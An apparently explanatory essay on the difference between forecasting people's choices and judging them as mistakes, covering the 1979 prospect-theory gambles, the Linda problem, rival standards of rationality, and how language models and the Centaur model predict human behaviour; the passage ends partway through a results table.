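# Predicting human choices versus judging them as mistakes

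## The difference between predicting a choice and judging it

The study of decision-making covers descriptive questions, about what people choose, and normative questions, about what they ought to choose. Philosophers often trace the distinction to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that what ought to be the case does not follow from what is the case without some further assumption. People can now get answers to both kinds of question from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. For example, a user can ask how most people would respond to an investment offer, and then whether those people would be making a mistake.

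Behavioural prediction means stating how likely each possible choice is. Researchers score these predictions against what people actually chose. Normative attribution means classing a choice as a mistake or as an expression of what the person wants. This requires a standard, meaning a rule or source of authority that determines whether a choice is correct or mistaken. One possible standard is "Take the option with the highest average payoff", and another is "Take whatever you would still want after an hour's thought". The same choice can be correct under one standard and mistaken under the other.

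### Two problems from 1979

In *Prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) gave students and university faculty pairs of options and asked, "Which of the following would you prefer?" One pair was 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure or an 80% chance of 4,000. Another was a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. Each gamble otherwise paid nothing. The median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month. The money was hypothetical, but respondents were asked to imagine that they really faced the choice. They answered anonymously and were told that there was no correct answer. Between 64 and 141 people answered each problem.

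In the first problem, 80% of participants chose a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. The second problem divided both probabilities by four, and 65% chose a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. Psychologists call the greater appeal of a guaranteed gain the certainty effect. An option's expected value, or average payoff, is the sum of each amount multiplied by its probability. In the first problem, the gamble's expected value is 0.8 × 4,000 = 3,200, so most participants chose the option worth 200 less on average. In the second, the expected values are 800 for the larger prize and 750 for the smaller, so most chose the option worth more on average.

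In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues gave 125 students at two Israeli universities scaled-down versions of the problems, with prizes of 3 and 4 instead of 3,000 and 4,000. This time the students played for real money and received the outcome of one randomly selected choice. The reversal appeared again over five choices without feedback, but it was much smaller.

| Problem | Option | Expected value in 1979 | Share choosing it, 1979 | Share choosing it, Erev and colleagues |
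|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,000 for sure | 3,000 | 80% | 58% |
| First | 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | 20% | 42% |
| Second | 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | 35% | 39% |
| Second | 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | 65% | 61% |

Once the students saw the outcome after every choice, 60% took the riskier option in the first problem and 62% in the second, so the reversal disappeared. The two studies differ in their stakes, whether the money was real, and how many choices each person made, so the gap between 20% and 42% has no single obvious cause.

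### The forecast and the verdict

A forecaster assigns a probability to each option. In the first problem, for example, the forecast might be 80% for the sure sum and 20% for the gamble, and in the second, 35% and 65%. A good forecaster asks about the conditions first, because a forecast of 80% for the sure sum would have been very inaccurate for students who had already watched a few rounds of outcomes.

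One common score for such forecasts is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to each person's actual choice, averaged over everyone. Lower scores are better. If 80 people out of 100 take the sure sum, a forecast of 80% for the sure sum and 20% for the gamble scores 0.50, and a forecast of 50% for each scores 0.69. A forecaster who puts 99% on the gamble because it pays more on average scores 3.69. The score does not depend on whether the 80 people chose well.

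Erev and colleagues ran a forecasting competition in 2015 on the same principle. They published the results of 90 choice problems with their own best model, invited other researchers to beat it, and withheld the results of a further study until after the deadline. They scored the 25 submissions on how well they predicted the new choices, so contestants had no reason to say which of those choices were errors.

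A judge must instead say whether a person who took the sure 3,000 made a mistake or chose what she wanted, and give the standard behind that verdict. An unsure judge may say that the choice was 70% likely to be a mistake, but you can't check that estimate by counting how many people took the sure sum. A verdict can also concern both answers together. An economist might accept either choice on its own and object only when someone combines the sure sum in the first problem with the 20% chance in the second.

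Suppose two financial advisers have read the 1979 results, and both forecast that the next group of similar respondents will split 80% to 20% in the first problem and 35% to 65% in the second. One thinks that a person who takes the sure sum is making a mistake, giving up 200 pounds on average because she gives too much weight to a guarantee. The other thinks that she likes certainty and is willing to pay 200 pounds for a guaranteed month's income, much as she might pay an insurer. The advisers will get the same NLL on this group and on every other group for which they make the same forecasts.

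*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) put both questions to language models about the same cases, although in a different field. The researchers wrote 697 scenarios, each about two people with identical qualifications who differ only in characteristics such as race, gender or age. They asked six models which person would probably be picked or get the better outcome, and separately which person should. In a scenario about a technician's job interview, Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would be picked, citing documented discrimination, but judged that the other candidate should be. GPT-5.5 treated the two candidates as equal in both answers.

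Bhargava and colleagues summarised such differences by subtracting the share of equal verdicts under the "likely" question from the share under the "should" question. The result averaged +0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and +0.52 for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.5 it was −0.14, or about zero when the prompt didn't tell the model to pick one candidate. Removing single words from a simplified prompt shifted the averages by up to 0.46 and changed the order of the models, so the ranking is less reliable than the basic finding that some models answer the two questions differently and others hardly do.

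Scoring answers to the "should" question also required a standard for what counts as right. Bhargava and colleagues chose equal treatment of equally qualified people, and acknowledge that defenders of affirmative action may prefer a different standard. The "likely" question avoids this dispute because its answers can in principle be checked against hiring records.

### Policy, reward function and planner

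Computer scientists who try to infer what people want from what they do have terms that can describe the advisers' disagreement. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use three of them. A policy describes what an agent does in every situation. Choosing the sure sum in the first problem and the 20% chance in the second is a small part of a policy. A reward function describes numerically what the agent wants. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's biases. In symbols, p(R) = π, where p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy.

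Each adviser's view can be written as a planner and a reward function, here with invented numbers. The adviser who sees a slip assumes that the person's reward is only money and that her planner is faulty. Suppose the planner treats an 80% chance as 70% but handles small chances correctly. The first gamble then seems worth 2,800, so she takes the sure 3,000. In the second problem, she compares 800 with 750 and takes the larger prize.

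In the other adviser's account, the planner works perfectly and the reward includes a bonus for a guaranteed result, worth 300 pounds to this person. The sure sum is now worth 3,300, against 3,200 for the gamble. In the second problem neither option is guaranteed, so the bonus doesn't apply and she again prefers 800 to 750. Both accounts yield the same two choices. A forecaster needs only the policy, but a judge must also make a claim about the planner and reward function behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot determine these.

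### Choosing, explaining and recommending

A language model can also choose between the same gambles itself, explain how people choose, or recommend a choice to somebody. Readers can easily mistake its answer for a prediction or a judgment.

A model that reports which option it prefers has made a choice of its own. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people in the United States three pairs of gambles similar to the classic ones. The choices of the leading models trained to reason step by step had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of an imaginary agent who always takes the highest expected value. For the people, the correlation was 0.14, probably in part because the researchers had selected gambles on which people tend to depart from that rule. The tables of *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) show a similar pattern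 for newer models. GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99% of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure sum and 3% of the time when it was lower. The older GPT-4o-mini took it 83% and 54% of the time, respectively.

A model that follows expected value this closely would presumably take the gamble in the 1979 problem. As a forecast of what people chose, that would be wrong for four out of five respondents. It would also be a leap to treat the model's choice as a judgment that caution is a mistake, since a person can prefer to gamble and still think that others are entitled to be cautious. The choice can change with the prompt, too. Ge and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to maximizing expected value, and that asking for a longer mathematical explanation often moved them part of the way back.

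Explaining how people choose requires describing the process behind the choice, but a forecast can be accurate without describing it. Prospect theory, the model that Kahneman and Tversky built on their results, replaces the amount of money with a subjective value V and the probability with a decision weight π (not the policy π above). The first gamble is then worth V(4,000) × π(0.8), plus the weighted value of winning nothing. In teaching notes also titled *Prospect theory*, Collins writes that the theory describes which decisions people make, but not how they make them or how they should. Erev and colleagues built a model without decision weights, in which people estimate the expected value and adjust it using small samples of imagined outcomes. The 12 best entries in their competition were all variants of this model.

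Language models give a further reason to distinguish how a choice is made from what is chosen. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 models to choose between standard and premium versions of everyday products. Every model chose the premium version more often when the prompt described the purchase as a treat or an upgrade than when it described it as practical, as people also tend to do. According to a recent theory of human choice, this happens because the buyer cares less about price and more about quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt analysed showed both changes. The study compared the models with the theory and did not test people on the same products, so the contrast depends on how accurately the theory describes human buyers.

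A recommendation concerns a particular person and a choice they have not yet made. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) has the model answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" on whether the person should take the action, separately from rating the risk and its own confidence. Such advice depends heavily on what the model infers about the person's goals. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) asked models how much of a household's money should go into stocks, and changed only the household's answer to a question about risk tolerance. The recommended share moved by 10.5 to 16.3 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 4.2 points when the same question was asked twice. In the 1979 gambles, an adviser who thinks most people who take the sure sum are making a mistake could still recommend it to someone whose rent is due tomorrow.

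### Systems that learn from choices

Some AI systems learn what people want by observing what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, designers often prefer to learn a reward function rather than copy the policy when the system has to outperform the people it learns from. Such a system must distinguish the choices it should copy from those it should correct. They note that most methods assume people choose optimally, or optimally apart from random noise.

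Suppose an assistant has watched a woman take the sure 3,000 pounds and now has to make a hundred similar choices on her behalf. It should predict that she would take the sure sum each time, whether she likes certainty or made a mistake. But what it should choose for her depends on which is true. If she likes certainty, it should take the sure sum each time, because the gamble would remove the security she was glad to give up the extra money for. If she made a mistake, it should take the gamble, which brings in 20,000 pounds more on average over the hundred choices, rather than repeat her error each time.

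## What makes a choice a mistake

To choose well for the woman who took the sure 3,000 pounds, the assistant needs a standard for judging whether she made a mistake. Researchers have mainly compared people's choices with four standards: a list of correct answers, the person's own aim, rules of consistency, and the best that someone with limited time and mental resources could do. The same choice often meets one of these standards but not another.

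### Answer keys

An answer key is a list of correct answers that doesn't depend on what people chose. A multiplication test has one, and psychologists who study judgment have often assumed that their questions do too. According to the German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991), Kahneman and Tversky showed errors of judgment by comparing a person's answer with an established fact or an accepted rule. Gigerenzer has long disputed which rules they were entitled to use.

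Expected value is the simplest standard for judging choices in the two problems. By that standard, choosing the sure sum is a mistake in the first problem, and choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 is correct in the second. But the standard needs a justification, because people may not value every dollar equally. Kahneman and Tversky point out that someone who needs $60,000 to buy a house may care a great deal about the last few dollars needed to reach that figure.

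An average also matters less to someone who chooses only once. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, recalls an example from the psychologist Lola Lopes. A person might refuse a coin toss that wins $2,000 or loses $1,000, yet accept 100 such tosses. A single toss earns $500 on average but loses money half the time. The chance of losing money over 100 tosses is less than one in 2,000.

Answer keys work better for the Linda problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 undergraduates about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to mark whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the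 second option.

Their answer breaks the conjunction rule, under which two things together can't be more probable than either one alone. If 5 in every 100 women who fit the description are bank tellers, then at most 5 in 100 can be feminist bank tellers, even if every teller is a feminist. We can judge the answer by this rule without knowing what Linda does for a living.

The students would have had a good excuse if they had read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried several other versions to test whether they had read it that way.

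| Version | Respondents | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to the first | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on, to win $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses | 36% |

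People who rate the statements separately have no reason to read the first as excluding feminists, but 82% of them broke the rule. Statistical training helped when the comparison was easy to see, but when the two statements were among eight to be ranked, 85% of doctoral students in decision science put them in the wrong order. Physicians did no better with similar problems about symptoms, breaking the rule 91% of the time on average. When asked afterwards, 60 of 62 physicians said they had read the symptoms as the researchers intended. Another 24 physicians discussed their errors with the researchers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

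Gigerenzer objects that "probable" can also mean plausible or supported by evidence. A student who understood the word that way gave a sensible answer to a different question. One of Tversky and Kahneman's students accepted the conjunction rule and then explained, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

The betting version of the Linda problem avoids the word "probable". A bet on "bank teller" pays whenever a bet on "feminist bank teller" pays, and sometimes when that bet doesn't, yet 56% chose the worse bet. Tversky and Kahneman found the same error with a die that had four green faces and two red ones. Students picked a sequence and could win $25 if it came up somewhere in 20 rolls. Any series of rolls that contains green-red-green-red-red-red also contains red-green-red-red-red, so the shorter sequence is the better bet. Of the students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer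 one, which has a larger share of green, the more common colour.

Gigerenzer also notes that the error largely disappears when researchers ask how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. This could mean that people misunderstood the original question. It could also mean that counting people makes it easier to notice that one group contains the other, in which case the original answer was still an error.

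The philosopher Peter Vranas identifies three reasons for Gigerenzer's reluctance to call such answers errors. First, some statisticians think that probabilities describe only how often something happens in a series of cases, so a probability for Linda alone would be meaningless. Second, statistical rules apply regardless of content and may conflict with the rules of ordinary conversation. Third, statisticians have rival rules. The first reason doesn't apply to the students who bet on "feminist bank teller", because theirs was the worse bet whatever probability means.

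Experts disagree more seriously about another of Kahneman and Tversky's examples, the cab problem. A cab causes an accident at night in a city where 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies the colours correctly 80% of the time says it was blue. If the citywide shares apply, the chance that it was blue is (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2), or about 41%. Many people answer 80%, which ignores the shares. According to Gigerenzer, the decision theorist Isaac Levi argued that using the shares would be the fallacy. The problem gives the share of each colour among all cabs, but not among cabs that have accidents. Whether 80% counts as a mistake therefore depends on which expert's answer is used as the standard.

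### The person's own aim

A choice can also be a mistake because it defeats the person's own goal. Suppose a shopper wants the cheaper of two identical jars of coffee, misreads an 8 on the label as a 3, and buys the more expensive one. She has a false belief about the price, and she would agree that she made a mistake once she saw the receipt. We can judge her choice a mistake without a theory of how she ought to spend her money.

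*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes three further ways to miss an aim. People can confuse the goal, like someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks but has "paer" in mind. They can plan badly, for example by using up their keys on the way to a gem and leaving it locked out of reach. Or they can have the right goal and plan but carry out the plan wrongly, for example by dropping a block in the wrong place.

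The researchers showed people animations of a figure making these mistakes and asked what it was trying to reach. In one, the figure uses a key on the first of two doors in front of a red gem, without collecting the other keys it needs, and gets stuck at the second. As soon as the first door opened, viewers recognised that the figure wanted the red gem, even though it could no longer reach it. A common computer model, which assumes people plan perfectly and only occasionally slip, instead raised its estimate that the goal was a yellow gem, because the figure could still reach that one without keys. The researchers' own model allowed for short-sighted plans, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with people's guesses across 16 animations.

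It isn't always clear which kind of mistake someone has made. Alanqary and colleagues give the example of a person who leaves home without their keys. If they turn back after one step, the mistake looks like a slip, but if they get as far as the bus stop, it looks like poor planning.

Any of these could have led a respondent in the 1979 study to tick the sure 3,000 instead of the gamble. One who meant to tick the gamble made a slip. One who misread 80% as 60% thought the gamble was worth 2,400 on average, and acted on a false belief. One who wanted the highest average payoff but didn't do the multiplication also chose the wrong option for her goal. One who imagined needing 3,000 for the rent chose well.

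This standard works for the misread price because the shopper has one relevant aim, and everybody knows what it is. It works less well when a person's aims conflict. Suppose a man resolves to give up dessert and, a few days later, knowingly eats a slice of cake. He wanted to keep his resolution, and he also wanted the cake. Anyone who calls eating the cake a mistake must first decide which aim counts. One option is to ask what he would choose after careful reflection, but that is another standard with its own difficulties.

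### Consistent choices

Economists often ask only whether people's choices are consistent, not what people should want. The usual test is expected utility theory, which gives each outcome x a number u(x), its utility to the person. For each option, the theory multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Under the theory, a rational person chooses the option with the highest total. The theory rests on axioms, which are basic rules of consistent choice.

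Utility need not be proportional to money, so the theory permits caution. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the amount she wins. The sure 3,000 then has a utility of 54.8, and the 80% chance of 4,000 has an expected utility of 0.8 × 63.2 = 50.6. She should take the sure sum, although the gamble pays 200 more on average. In the second problem, the 25% chance of 3,000 has an expected utility of 13.7 and the 20% chance of 4,000 has 12.6, so she should choose the smaller prize there too.

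The common pair of answers combines the sure sum in the first problem with the larger prize in the second. Kahneman and Tversky show that no utilities can produce it. Set u(0) = 0. Preferring the sure sum means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Preferring the 20% chance of the larger prize means that

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Dividing both sides by 0.25 gives

0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000),

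which contradicts the first inequality. Since 80% gave the common answer to one problem and 65% to the other, at least 45% of the respondents must have given both. Kahneman and Tversky report that more than half violated the theory in one direction or the other.

The theory doesn't show which answer is wrong. A person could become consistent by taking the gamble in the first problem or by choosing the 25% chance of 3,000 in the second. The assistant would treat her quite differently depending on which answer it corrected, because changing the first would make her bolder and changing the second would make her more cautious.

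The inconsistency matters because the second problem is equivalent to a 25% chance of facing the first. Kahneman and Tversky made this explicit in a two-stage version, where respondents chose an option from the first problem in advance, then had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of receiving the option they had chosen. In this version 78% chose the 3,000, compared with only 35% in the original second problem, so changing the description reversed the majority even though the final odds were identical.

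A defender of these respondents could say, like the second adviser in the 1979 example, that they place extra value on certainty. But when Kahneman and Tversky replaced the gains with losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000. If they valued certainty in general, they would have accepted the certain loss. The adviser could reply that people especially enjoy guaranteed gains and especially dislike guaranteed losses. But if an analyst can add a new desire to explain each result that doesn't fit, almost any set of choices will count as consistent.

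Kahneman and Tversky thought that departures from the theory had "normatively unacceptable consequences", and that people normally correct such choices once they notice the problem. On this view, the rules are partly the person's own, because she wants to follow them even when she fails to. This leaves open whether someone who understands the contradiction and keeps both answers has made a mistake.

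The case for consistent preferences is clearest when inconsistency costs money. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a pound each time to swap an item for one she prefers. After three swaps she has the item she started with and three pounds less. Economists call her a money pump. Gigerenzer replies that this seldom seems to happen. He, Hal Arkes and Ralph Hertwig reviewed more than 100 studies that reported such circular preferences and found no evidence that anyone had become a money pump. They also searched over a thousand articles on other supposed biases and found no signs of lower earnings, worse health or shorter lives. This is weak evidence that the biases are harmless, because an experiment that records only answers to a questionnaire could hardly detect such harm, but it does put the burden of proof on those who claim that the biases are harmful.

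Consistent people can also make mistakes. A shopper who reads every 8 as a 3 chooses consistently based on the prices she thinks she sees, but she will keep overpaying.

### Limited minds and real environments

Kahneman and Tversky attributed many of the answers they called errors to heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work well but sometimes lead to systematic errors. Some researchers agree that people use shortcuts but judge the shortcuts by how well they work for someone with limited time, or in the situations people usually face.

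Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, subtract the cost of thinking from the value of its result. The best heuristic h is the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost],

where E stands for the average over what might happen, u(result) is the utility of the decision that h leads to, and the cost covers the time and mental effort that h uses up. A careful method that improves a decision by 5 units but costs 8 units of effort is worse than a quick guess.

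If the first 1979 problem had involved real money, a respondent who cared only about money could have gained 200 pounds by thinking harder, about two days' income for the median family. That would have justified a minute's arithmetic. But the choices were hypothetical, so careful thought would have earned the respondents nothing. By this standard, a hasty answer could be sensible on the questionnaire but a mistake at a bank.

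Lieder and Griffiths review research that traces many violations of expected utility to the time and effort needed to gather information and attend to it. A shopper may skim price labels because the time needed to read each one twice is worth more than the money it would save. They also cite work that explains occasional lapses of self-control similarly, since resisting the cake takes effort that the man could use for something else.

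This approach can still reveal mistakes. In one set of planning problems, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time. In some perceptual tasks, such as judging which way most of a set of dots is moving, people spend longer gathering evidence than the added accuracy is worth. Someone who judged them by accuracy alone would have encouraged them to take even longer.

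It is less clear whether the approach provides a standard at all. In a summary of his thesis, Lieder (2020) redefines rationality as making the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. But Lieder and Griffiths write that resource rationality is not "designed as a new standard of normativity" and describe it as a tool for building models of the mind. When a model's predictions fail, they advise researchers to revise their assumptions about the task or about people's limitations. This is a reasonable way to explain behaviour but a risky way to find mistakes, because a researcher who keeps adding limitations to the model until a choice looks optimal will never find one.

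Gigerenzer judges a shortcut by its "functionality in the world", so he asks where people normally use it. In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics*, Gigerenzer (2018) argues that behavioral economists often mistake intelligent inferences for logical errors. In conversation, for example, people usually mention details because they matter, so it makes sense to use Linda's student politics when judging what she does now. Gigerenzer also objects to experiments that give people no chance to learn. In the 1960s Tversky helped run an experiment that gave each of 24 participants 1,000 trials, but the later studies used short written problems. In Erev and colleagues' study, students stopped reversing their choices once they saw the outcomes, which supports Gigerenzer's objection.

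The physicians were judging symptoms, which they did for a living, and they still broke the conjunction rule about as often as students judging Linda, which is evidence against Gigerenzer's view. The two gambles are also a difficult case for him, because he places lotteries with known odds among "small worlds", where people know every possible outcome and can calculate the best action. He thinks expected utility theory fails when people cannot list everything that might happen, as when they launch a new product or plan a war. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that the 1979 reversals show how badly people decide in daily life, but a weaker reason to call the reversals correct.

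Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism", or refusing to say what good reasoning is. Vranas concludes that Gigerenzer's main point is far less extreme. Part of the disagreement also comes from judging different things. Lieder and Griffiths assess habits, and skimming labels may be the best habit for a shopper who buys thousands of items a year. But the shopper at the till cares about the jar she is buying, and skimming left her with the wrong one when she misread the 8.

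### Whether experiments can show irrationality

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further and argued in 1981 that experiments could never show people to be fundamentally irrational (*Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, reprinted as Cohen, 2012). To call an answer irrational, a psychologist needs a rule of good reasoning. Cohen held that the only support for such rules comes from ordinary people's intuitions about particular cases, arranged into a coherent system. A theory of how people are able to reason rests on the same intuitions, much as a grammar rests on what native speakers find acceptable. In his view, people's underlying ability therefore can't conflict with the correct rules. When an answer seems wrong, either the person was distracted, lacked some mathematics or fell for an illusion, or the experimenter used the wrong rule.

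Behavioral and Brain Sciences published 29 commentaries on the article in 1981, including some by Kahneman, Tversky, Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett. In an earlier paper, Stich and Nisbett had argued against the idea that a rule is justified if it fits people's considered intuitions. Some people believe that a roulette wheel is due to land on black after a long run of reds, and they may still believe it after thinking it over, even though black is no more likely than before. Cohen could answer that they haven't thought for long enough, but then he needs a way to tell when they have.

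According to Gigerenzer, some commentators thought Cohen's quarrel with the psychologists was unfortunate and unnecessary. Cohen replied that people who accuse others of fallacies can't complain when they face the same accusation. Even if Cohen's argument is right, it shows only that people have a general ability to reason, and they can still make mistakes in particular choices. The students who bet on "feminist bank teller" may be able to understand the conjunction rule, but they still made the worse bet.

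### Four choices compared

The table applies each standard to choosing the sure sum in the first 1979 problem, giving the common answer to the Linda problem, misreading the price, and breaking a resolution by eating dessert.

| Choice | Answer key | Person's own aim | Consistent choice | Limited resources or real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum | Mistake if the key is expected value | Mistake if she wants the highest average payoff; correct if she needs 3,000 for rent | Acceptable alone; inconsistent with choosing the 20% chance of 4,000 | Mistake if 200 pounds was worth more to her than the extra thought |
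| Linda answer | Mistake if "probable" has its mathematical meaning | Mistake if she wants to win a bet; reasonable if she was giving an impression of Linda | Inconsistent, if she was comparing probabilities | Often a useful shortcut in conversation; a poor one for betting |
| Misread price | Mistake if the key is the cheaper jar | Mistake, because she wanted the cheaper jar | No verdict from one purchase | Skimming may be a good habit, even though it failed here |
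| Dessert | No agreed key | Depends on whether the resolution or the cake counts as his aim | He reversed his preference, but either day's could be the wrong one | Possibly excusable, if resisting took more effort than it was worth |

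## How language models predict human choices, and how well

Predicting a choice doesn't require any of these four standards. To predict how the next respondent will answer the first 1979 problem, a language model needs only some information about how people behave. Researchers get such predictions mainly by prompting a general model to answer as a person would, or by training a model further on records of what people did.

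### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer as a person in a study would. To forecast the 1979 answers, a researcher might describe a respondent in the prompt, such as a 22-year-old student living on a small grant, and ask the question. She would repeat this with several hundred descriptions and count how many simulated participants chose the sure sum. To forecast an experiment's result, she would show half of the simulated participants one version and half the other. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the predicted effect.

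*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to predict the results of 70 survey experiments from the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. Some of the results could have been in GPT-4's training data, but the correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when it was trained.

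A high correlation shows that the model can distinguish large effects from small ones, but its estimates of their sizes can still be wrong. If three treatments shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 3, 6 and 9 points correlate perfectly with the true effects. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. It was also less accurate on 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once, although experts' pooled forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's on those.

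Simulated participants reproduce interactions, where one effect depends on another, less reliably than main effects. For example, a discount might attract new customers but make no difference to regular ones. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions.

The product choices that Sun and colleagues collected suggest one reason. Calling a purchase a treat made the models choose the premium version more often, but it seldom made them both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality, the two interactions that the theory predicts for human buyers. In 62% of the combinations of model and prompt, only one sensitivity changed in the predicted direction, and in 12% neither did. The models did respond sensibly to price and quality in general. Doubling the premium version's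 relative price cut its share by 15 percentage points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised the share by 44. This evidence is indirect, because the models were choosing products, not forecasting sales. Still, a shop that used them as simulated customers might correctly predict that a new advert will increase sales of expensive jam, but badly misjudge how many of those customers a price rise would drive away.

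Language models predict a person's choices better when they have more information about that person. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes a project in which Park and colleagues built simulated participants from two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. The simulations matched the people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of her answers, her simulation would get about 68% right.

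A more capable chatbot doesn't necessarily behave more like a person. Developers first train a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then train it further to make it more useful, a stage called post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that this second stage makes models behave less like people, whatever their size or family. Base models are still becoming more human-like with each generation, but post-training now takes them further from human behaviour than it used to. This fits Ge and colleagues' finding that models trained to reason step by step nearly always take the gamble with the higher expected value.

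Predicting which of two messages will persuade more people on average is easier than reproducing individuals' choices, which may explain why GPT-4 succeeded with survey experiments even though it had also gone through post-training. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes that simulated samples sometimes approximate people but are unreliable. It mainly studies ways to use the predictions without replacing human participants.

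### Training a model on what people did

The second method is to train a large model on records of human behaviour from many experiments so that it can predict new behaviour. The result is called a cognitive foundation model. The best known is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. It is built on Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters.

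Researchers assembled the Psych-101 dataset, which covers 160 psychological experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices. They rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text. Each participant's session became one long document, with the instructions first and then everything the participant saw, chose and learned, in order.

*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reproduces part of a session about planting trees. The participant must learn which kinds of tree grow best in each of two gardens. She sees a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 in the North garden and presses J to reject it. She gets 0 points and learns that planting it would have earned her 50.

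Binz and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, which means they continued its training on a narrower set of data. They left the original parameters alone and added small trainable parts called low-rank adapters. A layer of the model normally multiplies its input X by a table of weights W. With an adapter, its output becomes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

Training leaves W fixed and adjusts two much thinner tables, L₁ and L₂, while α sets how strongly they affect the layer's output. In a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, W holds 64 million numbers. Centaur's adapters have rank 8, so L₁ would be 8,000 by 8 and L₂ would be 8 by 8,000, for a total of 128,000 numbers. The adapters increased the whole model's parameter count by only 0.15%. One pass through Psych-101 took about five days on a single high-end graphics processor.

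At each choice in a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible response. Training then adjusts the adapters to raise the probability of the response the participant gave. Binz and colleagues ignored the model's predictions for the rest of the text, so that it would learn to predict what people do rather than how experimenters write instructions.

### What the training score rewards

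The score that training lowers is the NLL, the same score as for the 1979 forecasts. Written out for T choices, it is

NLL = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T),

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first choice people made, p₂ to the second, and so on.

In the earlier example, 80 of 100 people take the sure sum. A forecast of 80% scores −ln 0.8 = 0.223 for each of them and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 for each of the 20 who gamble, an average of 0.50. A forecast of 50% scores 0.69 for everyone. If the forecaster has to give the same forecast for all 100 people, the best average score she can get is 0.50. To get a lower score, she has to know something about who will gamble.

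Suppose an economist marks the gamble as the correct answer. The two forecasts still score 0.50 and 0.69, and they would score the same if she marked the sure sum instead, because the formula doesn't use her marks. Centaur's training therefore doesn't use any judgment of which choice was right.

This is true even when the text shows that a choice turned out badly. The record of the tree includes the 50 points that the participant missed, but training still rewards the model for predicting that she would press J. The missed points matter only for predicting what she will do next, since she may well accept the next leafy tree.

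### How well Centaur predicts

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. They compared it with the original Llama and with cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task, including a version of prospect theory. They then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in the training data.

| Test | What was new | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
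|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psych-101 | The participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Search for rewards over two steps | The story: magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Repeated choice between options with unknown rewards | The structure: three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
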